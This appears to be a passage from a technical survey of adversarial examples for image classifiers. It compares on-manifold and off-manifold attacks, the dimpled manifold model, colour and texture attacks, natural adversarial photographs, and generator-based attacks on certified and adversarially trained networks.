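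On FONTS, the attack fooled the classifier by turning and slanting letters. On the learned manifolds, its changes were subtler but still meaningful, such as removing the tail of an "8" or the collar of a pullover. On-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. The results for faces are weak evidence because the generators reproduced faces poorly and most of the altered images looked unrealistic.

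### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles

Researchers can also use FONTS to measure how far an ordinary adversarial example lies from the manifold. Stutz and colleagues ran PGD with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, then searched for the position, slant, size and rotation that gave the most similar image on the manifold. This was almost always the original test image, which means the attack had left the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction. The manifold for EMNIST is unknown, so they approximated it with a flat patch through the test image, based on 50 similar images, and got the same result.

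Their explanation is that a well-trained network has almost no loss anywhere on the manifold near a typical image. If the loss doesn't change along the manifold, its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold, and PGD follows the gradient off the manifold. This argument can't apply everywhere, since the loss has to rise somewhere on the way to an on-manifold adversarial example.

A random change to an image would produce nearly the same measurement. In an image of 784 pixels, such a change has, on average, only 6/784 of its squared length along any six given directions, so it would move the image away from the FONTS manifold by about 99.6% of the change's length. For a patch with 50 dimensions, the distance would be about 97%. The measurements show that ordinary adversarial examples are off the manifold, but not that networks are especially vulnerable to changes perpendicular to it.

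### How far an attack must go along the manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) compared the direction of ordinary attacks with chance and measured how much farther an attacker must go when confined to the manifold. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder. For each test image, they slightly changed each number in the autoencoder's code, one at a time, and recorded how the rebuilt image changed. These changes define a flat patch that approximates the manifold around that image. The patch had 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only goldfish and white sharks.

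An on-manifold version of PGD projects each gradient onto the patch before taking a step. An off-manifold version removes the part of the gradient that lies along the patch. Both stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. In the table, the first two result columns give the full length of a change divided by the length of its part along the patch, so a higher number means the change is closer to perpendicular to the patch. The last two give the average distance a restricted attack needed divided by the distance unrestricted PGD needed.

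| Images | Random change: full length ÷ part along patch | PGD change: full length ÷ part along patch | On-manifold attack distance | Off-manifold attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which ordinary attacks avoided the manifold more than a random change would, and the difference was slight. On MNIST, they moved along it about twice as much as a random change would. Even so, an attacker who can't use the manifold directions does almost as well as an unrestricted one, while an attacker who can use only those directions must move the image 3.6 to 6.2 times as far.

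A short calculation accounts for most of this gap. Close to an image, a network behaves almost like a linear classifier. Let $g$ be the gradient that an attacker follows and $g_S$ the part of it inside a set of allowed directions $S$. If $S$ contains $k$ of the $n$ dimensions, then for a linear classifier

$$\frac{\text{distance needed within } S}{\text{distance needed without restriction}}=\frac{\|g\|_2}{\|g_S\|_2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}} ,$$

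where the last step assumes that the gradient is spread evenly over all directions. The exact ratio is the one in the table's column for PGD changes, and it nearly matches the measured on-manifold distances. The even-spread estimate, in the column for random changes, is also fairly close except on MNIST. On-manifold attacks have to go farther mainly because the manifold offers so few directions.

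Shamir and colleagues propose a more specific account, the dimpled manifold model. Early in training, the boundary between two classes moves close to the manifold and runs alongside it. Later, training bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An attacker can then push an image across the boundary by moving it a tiny distance off the manifold. In toy examples with two or three dimensions, they observed both phases. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But many other accounts of training would also fit this one curve.

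The manifold estimates behind the distances are rough. On average, the rebuilt images differed from the originals by a straight-line distance of 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, whereas the on-manifold attacks moved images by only 1.9 and 0.85. The attacks therefore started from images well off the estimated manifold and moved parallel to it. The ImageNet changes amount to about half a step per pixel value on the 256-step scale, which nobody would see. They can't have changed a shark into a goldfish, but they aren't meaningful edits either. On CIFAR-10, the changes were visible and tended to make images look more like the target class. One attack, for example, coloured a plane and shortened its wings so that it looked more like a bird, but nobody checked whether people still saw a plane.

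Other measurements confirm that the boundary is close in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched, for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, for the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. For a standard network, even the fiftieth change was hard to notice. For an adversarially trained one, the changes became noticeable at about the twentieth direction, because adversarial training had pushed the boundary away and flattened it.

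### Class regions that fill pixel space

If a network's class regions reach into almost every part of pixel space, an attacker can find one nearby in almost any direction. Salvatore and colleagues tested this idea with the altered noise images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they treat as samples from that class's region. The cruder of their two measures of the region's dimension is the participation ratio,

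$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. For CIFAR-10, it was about 3,060 for a standard network's regions and about 10 for the photographs.

The gap is wider for large images. For images with 150,528 pixel values, the class regions of a standard ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with written descriptions, gave similar results. Its region for a meaningless string of letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

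To connect size with vulnerability, they model a class region as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions at a random place in a space of $D$ dimensions, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance from a random image $x$ to this ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{E})^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2 .$$

Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each of the $D-d$ dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no width adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid. In the other $d$ dimensions, the image only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface, at a typical radius of $R$. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid that extends in few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all of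 them.

The model explains the trend but not the small size of real attacks. The usual attack on a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, which gives a squared distance of at most about 3. So even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is about four times too far away for this attack to reach.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%. More robust networks had class regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions were farther from random noise. The average participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust networks. In one of these, with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for "horse", "dog" and "deer" had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and samples from them looked recognisably like those animals. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples looked like noise.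 Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

The two findings are not independent, because every sample started as noise. If a region is close to the starting point, the sample barely changes and keeps the noise's variance in all directions, so a short distance tends to produce a high participation ratio and therefore a high dimension estimate. The region actually has the full 3,072 dimensions in every network, since a small enough change to an image leaves the network's confidence above 90%. The estimates therefore describe how widely the samples spread, not the region's actual dimension. The comparison also doesn't show that shrinking the regions makes a network robust, because adversarial training could cause both the smaller regions and the robustness.

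The results mainly concern off-manifold images, since nearly all of the regions' volume contains no photographs. Even in robust networks, the regions' principal directions overlapped with those of photographs little more than chance would predict. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that off-manifold behaviour can't fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz found them on the manifold too.

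### Attacks with a fixed budget

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measures how often attacks succeed, rather than how large a change they need. Its latent attack changes the codes of variational autoencoders that take the class label as an extra input. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while the latent attack could change the code by up to 1 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

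Their ImageNet figures come from Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, and cover a much smaller task than full ImageNet classification. Lin and colleagues selected 76,680 pictures from ten broad groups of ImageNet classes and trained a StyleGAN generator on most of them. They then replaced each picture with the closest image the generator could produce, so all training and test images lie exactly on the generator's manifold. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, or each number in the latent code by up to 0.02.

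The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. "Latent" training uses examples from the latent attack, and "both" uses latent and PGD examples.

| Images | Training | No attack | PGD | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| | PGD | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| | Latent | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| | Both | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
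| | PGD | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| | Latent | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| | Both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet subset | Standard | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| | PGD | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| | Latent | 78.1 | 0.25 | 27.5 |
| | Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

(For the ImageNet network with latent training, Xiao and colleagues print 0.03% under PGD, but that figure belongs to a different network in the original results.)

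Against standard networks, the latent attack was stronger than PGD only on CIFAR-10 in this table, and by just two percentage points. It was also stronger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where accuracy was 0.3% under the latent attack and 7.3% under PGD. PGD was stronger on MNIST and the ImageNet subset, so the general conclusion that on-manifold attacks succeed more often is too broad for standard networks. Against networks trained on PGD examples, however, the latent attack was far stronger on every dataset. On MNIST, such a network classified 95.5% of images correctly under PGD but only 15.5% under the latent attack.

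The CIFAR-10 figures probably overstate the latent attack's strength. The attack replaces each photograph with the autoencoder's reconstruction before altering it, and Xiao and colleagues report that even small changes to the code produced blurred images. A classifier trained on sharp photographs may misclassify blurred ones even without an attack, and the results don't include accuracy on unattacked reconstructions. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by also training the networks on reconstructed images. Their PGD-trained networks still had only 7.2% accuracy under the latent attack. But a single generator covered all ten groups, so only the small limit on changes to the code kept images from changing class.

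Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack without a generator. They computed the principal directions, or eigenvectors, of each class's training images and let PGD change an image only along some of them:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x+A_y^{\top}\Delta),y\big).$$

The rows of $A_y$ are the chosen eigenvectors for class $y$. An attack counts as on-manifold if it uses the 500 directions in which the class varies most, and off-manifold if it uses the 500 in which the class varies least. For CIFAR-10, the robust network was trained with PGD at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. A standard network's accuracy fell to 12% under attacks in the high-variance directions, 22% under attacks in the low-variance directions, and about 5% under unrestricted PGD.

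For the robust network, the evidence is unclear. The two accuracies for 1,000 directions are 58.7% and 66.4%, but in the text the lower one is for the low-variance directions, which contradicts the heading. Both are below the network's 73.2% under unrestricted PGD. An attacker with 1,000 directions can't do better than one with all 3,072 and the same budget, so either the budgets differed or the unrestricted attack missed many adversarial examples.

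### Which attacks are easier

The distances measured by Shamir and colleagues don't contradict the success rates measured by Xiao and colleagues. A latent limit of 0.1 and a pixel limit of 8/255 have no common unit, and the latent attack would succeed more often with a larger limit. A small change to an image's code can change its pixels a lot, so the latent attack can have a high success rate even if on-manifold examples are several times farther away in pixel space.

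The eigenvector attack does use a common unit, but it compares two sets of equal size, each with 500 of the 3,072 directions. If the gradient were spread evenly over all directions, either attack would have to move about 2.5 times as far as unrestricted PGD. The difference between 12% and 22% accuracy suggests that a high-variance direction is somewhat more useful to the attacker than a low-variance one. Shamir and colleagues instead compared 128 manifold directions with the 2,944 others. Their off-manifold attacker has 23 times as many directions to choose from, which outweighs a modest difference in how useful each one is.

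Some of the gap between the two studies remains. The on-manifold attack on CIFAR-10 needed an average distance of 1.9 in a patch with 128 dimensions. By the even-spread estimate, having 500 directions would reduce this to about 0.95, still larger than a limit of 0.5. The two studies used different classifiers, which may account for the rest.

A set of 500 eigenvectors is also unlikely to describe the manifold. The photographs of one CIFAR-10 class seem to vary in only about 20 independent ways around any given image. A curved manifold can bend through many more directions than that, but a flat space that contains all of them also contains many images that are not photographs. The average of two pictures of horses, for example, lies in the flat space of horse pictures but looks like a double exposure. A flat patch around a single image is a closer approximation, but even the patches with 128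 and 3,584 dimensions probably have too many dimensions. With 20 dimensions, the even-spread estimate would put on-manifold examples about 12 times as far away as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and about 87 times as far on ImageNet.

So leaving the manifold is easier for an attacker with a limited pixel budget. An attacker whose only constraint is that the image look real can make the larger pixel changes needed to stay on the manifold. On the ImageNet subset, a small change to the code fooled a standard network on nearly every image. PGD training protects much less against the second attacker than against the first.

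### What adversarial training leaves out

The dimpled manifold model predicts this weakness. According to Shamir and colleagues, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so attackers have to go farther off the manifold, but the distance they have to go along it hardly changes.

Xiao and colleagues derive a similar result for Gaussian data. Two classes have opposite means and the same covariance, and the model learns the mean and covariance by maximising the likelihood of the data. Let $\lambda$ be the variance along one principal direction, and let $L$ be the price that the attacker pays for each unit of squared change, so a high price corresponds to a small budget. Their proof shows that the best ordinary attack raises the average loss in this direction by

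$$\frac12\left[\Big(1+\frac{1}{L\lambda-1}\Big)^2-1\right].$$

The increase is about 0.01 when $L\lambda$ is 100 and 1.5 when $L\lambda$ is 2. The attacker therefore concentrates on directions with little variance, and if the data don't vary at all in some direction, the possible loss is infinite.

Adversarial training responds by fitting a distribution that is wider in those directions. The ratio of the new variance to the true one is

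$$\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\lambda}=\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda}} .$$

The variance grows by only 2% in the direction where $L\lambda$ is 100, but by 87% in the direction where $L\lambda$ is 2. The model has adapted mainly to off-manifold changes and barely to changes along the manifold. A latent attack differs because the same change to the code moves the data farther in directions where they vary more. If the data lie exactly in a flat manifold, training on latent attacks increases the variance by the same factor in every manifold direction and adds none off the manifold.

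Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with this pattern. After PGD training, the adversarial examples had more variance than clean images in the directions where clean images vary least. After latent training, the extra variance was in the directions where clean images vary most.

The theorems, however, are about likelihood, not classification errors. In this model, a point slightly off a thin manifold has an enormous loss even if the classifier still labels it correctly. The formulas for adversarial training also apply to a modified problem, which limits the average size of the attacks instead of the size of each one. These results explain why an attacker with a pixel budget rarely produces on-manifold training examples, but not how many errors a network will make on those examples.

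### On-manifold errors and ordinary test errors

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new data from the same source as the training data, which an ordinary test set could in principle include. To test this, they trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. On FONTS and EMNIST, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew. The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators' images were less like real test errors. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed with the amount of data.

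A low test error doesn't rule out on-manifold attacks. The network for the 500-dimensional spheres made no errors on 20 million test points, yet an attack found mistakes close to typical points on the manifold. On-manifold examples can be generalisation errors that are too rare to appear in a test set. More data should make them less common, but the experiments don't show how much would remove them.

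The same distinction helps explain why ordinary adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images. Besides its actual task, the network has to learn to handle noise patterns that real data don't contain. On FONTS, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of standard training.

### Training on on-manifold examples

If on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, training on them should improve accuracy on clean data. Stutz and colleagues therefore moved adversarial training into latent space:

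$$\min_w\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta);w),y_n\big).$$

Here $z_n$ is the code of training image $n$, and $w$ is the network's weights. On FONTS, this clearly reduced the test error, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate. Training on the worst-case shifts, slants, rotations and size changes restored the benefit on both datasets without a learned generator, and worked better than applying them at random.

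The method needed a separate generator for each class. When one generator covered all classes, the attack sometimes turned one character into another, even after Stutz and colleagues reduced the limit on changes to the code from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on these images taught the network wrong labels, and its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower than with standard training.

Results on larger images are mixed. On the ImageNet subset, where the generator manifold and the data coincide, latent training raised clean accuracy from 74.7% to 78.1%, or to 80.8% when it used a weaker one-step attack. Latent training with the blurry autoencoders of Xiao and colleagues lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.3% to 45.2% on CIFAR-100. Training along the top 100 eigenvectors, which needs no generator, gave the best clean accuracy (96.2%) in their CIFAR-10 eigenvector experiments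 but no gain on CIFAR-100.

On-manifold training gives almost no protection against ordinary attacks. On the ImageNet subset, the network with latent training had 0.25% accuracy under PGD. Training on both kinds of examples protected against both, although accuracy under the latent attack was 20.5%, compared with 27.5% for latent training alone. Lin and colleagues found that this combined training improved accuracy by about ten percentage points over PGD training against some attacks not used in training, including artificial fog. However, the latent attacks always used the generator that had produced the training examples. A different or better generator could produce realistic images that the training never covered.

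## Attack experiments that edit images or search a generator

An attack that follows an estimated manifold is only as realistic as the estimate. Unaltered photographs avoid this problem because they are real data. A photograph that people recognise but a classifier misclassifies is an unrestricted adversarial example.

### Photographs that classifiers get wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered 7,500 photographs of this kind into a test set called ImageNet-A. They started from 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that every mistake would be serious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded labelled pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two ResNet-50 networks, a common design at the time. They kept a picture only if both networks misclassified it in each of ten crops and neither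 gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then allowed at most 15 pictures for each type of confusion and chose by hand clear pictures that showed only one class. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after filtering by the networks, 1,452 after the limit on each type of confusion, and 80 after selection by hand.

Ordinary networks usually score 90% or more on standard ImageNet pictures of these classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 scored 2.2% and ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. Adversarial training didn't help; the score was 1.7%, compared with 2.2% for a standard ResNet-50. The best network in the paper, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, scored 28.2%, while graduate students on the project got about 90% right. All of these networks date from 2021 or earlier. Later models trained on far larger collections of captioned web pictures get most of ImageNet-A right, so the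 old scores don't show how well systems from 2025 and 2026 perform.

The search by Hendrycks and colleagues shows that such difficult photographs exist. It found about one for every thousand dragonfly downloads, and the researchers say they could have picked hundreds more. Because they chose the pictures for their difficulty, a score of 2% doesn't mean that a network fails on 98% of all photographs. The 11% of dragonfly pictures that passed the filter isn't an error rate either, because the ten-crop rule can throw out pictures that a network would get wrong in normal use, and wrong or unclear user labels can let through pictures that it didn't misclassify.

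Scores are more informative for networks that played no part in the selection. A newly trained ResNet-50 got only 2.2% right. If its mistakes had been independent of those made by the two filter networks, it would have done about as well on the selected pictures as on the other downloads. But the selection lowers scores most for networks that resemble ResNet-50. Unlike ResNet-50, DeiT-base has no convolutions, so part of its lead may come from making different mistakes rather than fewer.

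The pictures in ImageNet-A are real but unusual. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, ImageNet-A was about 50 from ImageNet's test images, whereas two parts of ImageNet were about 1 apart. They lie on the manifold of photographs, but in a region that ImageNet rarely covers.

### Shifting every colour at once

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and concluded that networks may rely too heavily on colour, texture and background, all of which an attacker can change.

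Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed only the colours. They described each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid the colour is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue components). Their attack adds one number $\delta_H$ to the hue of every pixel and another number $\delta_S$ to the saturation, and keeps the value fixed. It looks for a small saturation shift that changes the classifier's answer:

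$$\min|\delta_S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
x^*_H=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1\\
x^*_S=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,0,1)\\
x^*_V=x_V\\
f(x^*)\neq f(x)
\end{cases}$$

The attack needs no gradients. It tries up to 1,000 random shifts per image, drawing the hue shift from the whole colour wheel and allowing larger saturation shifts as the trials go on.

VGG16, a standard network, fell from 93.6% to 5.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. It had trained only on small changes to each pixel value, whereas a hue shift can turn a red pixel blue. A VGG16 that had also trained on randomly shifted images kept 69.1% accuracy.

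These accuracies are for the worst of up to 1,000 versions of each image. A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images, so most accidental colour changes would do much less harm than the attack. The attacker can adjust only two numbers, which gives little control over which wrong class the model predicts. An attack that aimed for a particular wrong class succeeded 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10.

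Hosseini and Poovendran assume that the true class stays the same because people identify objects more by shape than by colour. This is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, but a hue shift could make a picture of an orange look like a lemon. Even when the class doesn't change, the image may leave the data manifold, since a shift that turns the grass purple also recolours the horse standing on it. Keeping a colour's value fixed also doesn't keep its apparent brightness the same. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value, but the blue looks much darker.

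### Choosing natural colours and textures

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, tried to restrict the attack to colours that could occur. They used a colourisation network $C$, which adds natural colours to black-and-white photographs. Its inputs are the lightness of the image $X_L$, a few colour hints $X_{ab}$ and a mask $M$ that marks where the hints apply. The attack keeps the lightness and the network's weights fixed, and optimises the hints and the mask:

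$$\min_{M,\,X_{ab}}\;J\big(f(C(X_L,X_{ab},M)),t\big).$$

The loss $J$ falls as the attacked classifier $f$ becomes more confident in the wrong class $t$ that the attacker has chosen.

Some objects, such as umbrellas, can be any colour, while others, such as roads, are nearly always grey. The researchers therefore grouped the pixels of each image into eight clusters by colour and measured how uncertain the colourisation network was about each cluster. The attack starts from 50 hints that give the original colours of the most predictable clusters, which leaves it freer to repaint the rest. When the researchers let the attack change the network's weights instead, the colours stopped looking realistic but often matched the target class. In one case, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the car on it as a tench, a type of fish.

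A second attack copies texture from a photograph of the target class, choosing the photograph whose features are closest to those of the attacked image. In the main experiments it minimises

$$250\,L_{\text{texture}}+0.001\,J .$$

The texture loss compares which features of a pretrained network tend to occur together in the two images, regardless of where they occur. The attack doesn't directly limit the size of the change, but it stops after 14 optimisation steps because an image can turn into something like a stylised painting if the attack isn't carefully controlled.

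With full access to the network, both attacks produced the chosen wrong answer for 98% to 100% of the ImageNet pictures, drawn from ten classes, on three standard networks. The hue and saturation attack succeeded on 1.2% in the same kind of test. The next table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified when the attack had targeted ResNet-50. The ranges cover four settings of each attack by Bhattad and colleagues.

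| Attack | ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated pixel attack | 100 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Colour | 99.8–100 | 6.5–17.4 | 10.0–19.4 |
| Texture | 99.0–100 | 10.9–22.3 | 2.1–6.9 |

The colour and texture changes transferred better than pixel noise, but most still failed on a network they were not made for. Adversarial training made no clear difference to the colour attack but cut the texture attack's success by more than two-thirds. This may be because the texture changes are fine-grained, and so more like the noise used in adversarial training, whereas the colour changes are large and smooth. The test did not measure how well the adversarially trained network resists colours or textures optimised directly against it.

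The researchers also asked people which of two pictures looked real, but not what the pictures showed, so they too had to assume that the class had not changed. Later colour attacks were designed to look more realistic. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), an attack called ColorFool gives special treatment to regions where people notice odd colours, such as sky, water, plants and human figures. The paper's own attack uses a library of colour distributions and refines the result with gradients from a substitute model. Fazlija and colleagues have since tested whether people notice several colour attacks, including the hue and saturation shift.

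### Sampling around a latent code

A generator lets the attacker change shapes as well as colours and textures. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN generator $G$ and a separate network, the inverter $I$, which finds a code for a given image. The inverter learns to recover codes from generated images and to produce codes from which the generator can rebuild real ones. The attack then looks for the nearest code whose image changes the classifier's answer:

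$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x).$$

The simpler of the two search methods draws 5,000 random codes close to $I(x)$ and widens the range by 0.01 at a time until at least one generated image changes the classifier's prediction. Of the images that do, it keeps the one whose code is closest to $I(x)$. The other method starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, which is about four times faster. Neither method needs gradients, so both also work on decision trees.

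On 100 MNIST digits, the average distance in latent space was 1.24 for a small random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a neural network with 98.7% accuracy. Across 80 classifiers, more accurate models also tended to need larger changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest using this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data.

However, the distance is an imperfect measure of robustness because the search doesn't check whether the image's true class has changed. Against a perfect classifier, the search would continue until a "5" had become another digit and count this as a success. Accurate classifiers would therefore show larger distances even if many of the final images had changed class. In another experiment, the attack changed a classifier's output from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower, so "tower" may be the correct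 label for some of these images.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large moves can change the class. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people judged 88% of the images made to attack the random forest to look handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to attack LeNet. The researchers didn't ask which digit the images showed.

### Generating an image of a requested class

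Song and colleagues generated images without starting from an original and had people check their class. Their generator, $g(z,y)$, takes a random code and a class label. It is part of a GAN with an auxiliary classifier $c$, which is trained to predict the class of real and generated images.

The attacker chooses a source class $y_s$, which people should see in the image, and a target class $y_t$, which the attacked classifier should report. The program draws a random code $z^0$ and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

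$$L=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2 ,$$

where

$$\begin{aligned}
L_0&=-\log f\big(y_t\mid g(z,y_s)\big),\\
L_1&=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\},\\
L_2&=-\log c\big(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

$L_0$ is low when the attacked classifier $f$ is confident in the wrong class. $L_1$ is zero as long as each of the $m$ numbers in the code stays within $\epsilon$ of its starting value, and rises beyond that. Without $L_1$, the search might end at the same image every time. $L_2$ is low when the auxiliary classifier $c$ still assigns the image to the source class. The idea is that the two classifiers make different mistakes, so an image that fools $f$ but not $c$ probably still belongs to the source class.

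If the classifier isn't fooled after a fixed number of steps, the program draws a new code and starts again. An untargeted version accepts any wrong class.

The auxiliary classifier had a smaller role in the experiments than in the formula. Its weight $\lambda_2$ was 100 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and for the CelebA faces, but zero in every MNIST experiment. On MNIST, the auxiliary classifier only helped train the generator, so the search did not check whether an image meant to be a "5" was still a "5".

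The attack keeps only images that the classifier gets wrong. Unusually, the paper's success rate is the share of these images that people assign to the source class, so it doesn't count failed searches.

Song and colleagues explain the attack by applying the linear argument for pixel attacks to the numbers in the generator's input code. They also argue that the classifier is likely to make a mistake before the generator draws the wrong class, because the generator turns a short code into many pixels, while the classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. The human labels are much better evidence for this than the supporting theorem, which covers random linear maps with independent entries and so describes a trained generator poorly.

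### Why certified defences do not stop the attack

A certified defence can prove that no change to a particular image within a stated limit will alter the classifier's answer. Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST networks, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong, both with a limit of 0.1 per pixel. For each network, the attack produced 1,000 misclassified images of every digit. People labelled 86.6% of the images for the first network and 88.8% for the second as the intended digit.

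The rates for the digit "1" were much lower, at 48.3% and 57.3%, while those for the other digits ranged from 81% to 97%. A "1" is little more than a single stroke, so there may be few ways to change it that fool the classifier and keep it readable as a "1".

These results are compatible with the certificates, which prove that norm-bounded attacks within the limit can succeed on at most 35.0% of digits for the first network and 5.8% for the second. Each proof applies only to the images inside a small box around one MNIST digit. A network certified on a particular "5" classifies every image in that digit's box as "5", so a generated "5" that it misclassifies must lie outside all such boxes. The boxes contain only a small part of all the images that people would read as digits, and the generator can produce the others.

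The percentages also have different denominators. The 5.8% is an upper bound on the share of MNIST digits for which a small change could cause an error, while the 88.8% is the share of misclassified generated images that people accept. Neither number constrains the other, so the certificates remain valid.

PGD can reach similar success rates if its limit is raised well above 0.1, but the changes become easier to see. Song and colleagues raised it to 0.31 for the first network and 0.2 for the second, then paired each adversarial image with a real digit and asked people to pick out the artificial one. People picked correctly 92.9% of the time for the first network and 87.6% for the second with PGD images, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% with generated ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits looked more natural than the PGD images, but people could still usually tell them from real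 ones.

### Adversarially trained networks and later tests

The search also worked against adversarially trained networks. By the same human-checked measure, its success rate was 85.2% on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on CelebA. The figures for PGD were 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5%, but they use a different measure, the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies.

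Song and colleagues attacked only defended networks directly. They tested whether the images made against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues also fooled other networks, using only images that people had accepted. A network of the same design without adversarial training classified 95.1% of them correctly, and a standard ResNet classified 92.7% correctly, so the attack had mostly found digits that one network misread. The two certified networks did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. Adding optimised pixel noise of up to 0.3 lowered the accuracy of the first two networks to 78.3% and 73.8%, but such noise can take an image off the manifold, so these results aren't evidence that on-manifold examples transfer well.

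Li, Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, directly attacked MobileNet-V2, a small standard image network. They trained a GAN whose input code has separate parts for the class, two meaningful properties and everything else. Their attack searches for images that fool the network by changing only the two properties, in steps of 0.01. It succeeded on 88.6% of MNIST digits and 86.0% of photographs of steel defects. Almost every digit that fooled MobileNet-V2 also fooled two other standard networks.

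This near-perfect transfer is much higher than in the earlier MNIST result. The networks may share a weakness, or some of the digits may no longer have shown their original class. In one example, a gap opened in the lower left of a "0" until the network classified it as a "7". The success rate counts any answer that differs from the original label, so it would include an image that really had become another digit. Song and colleagues used a human check to remove such images before they measured transfer. But the two studies also used different generators and targets, so the human check may account for only part of the difference.

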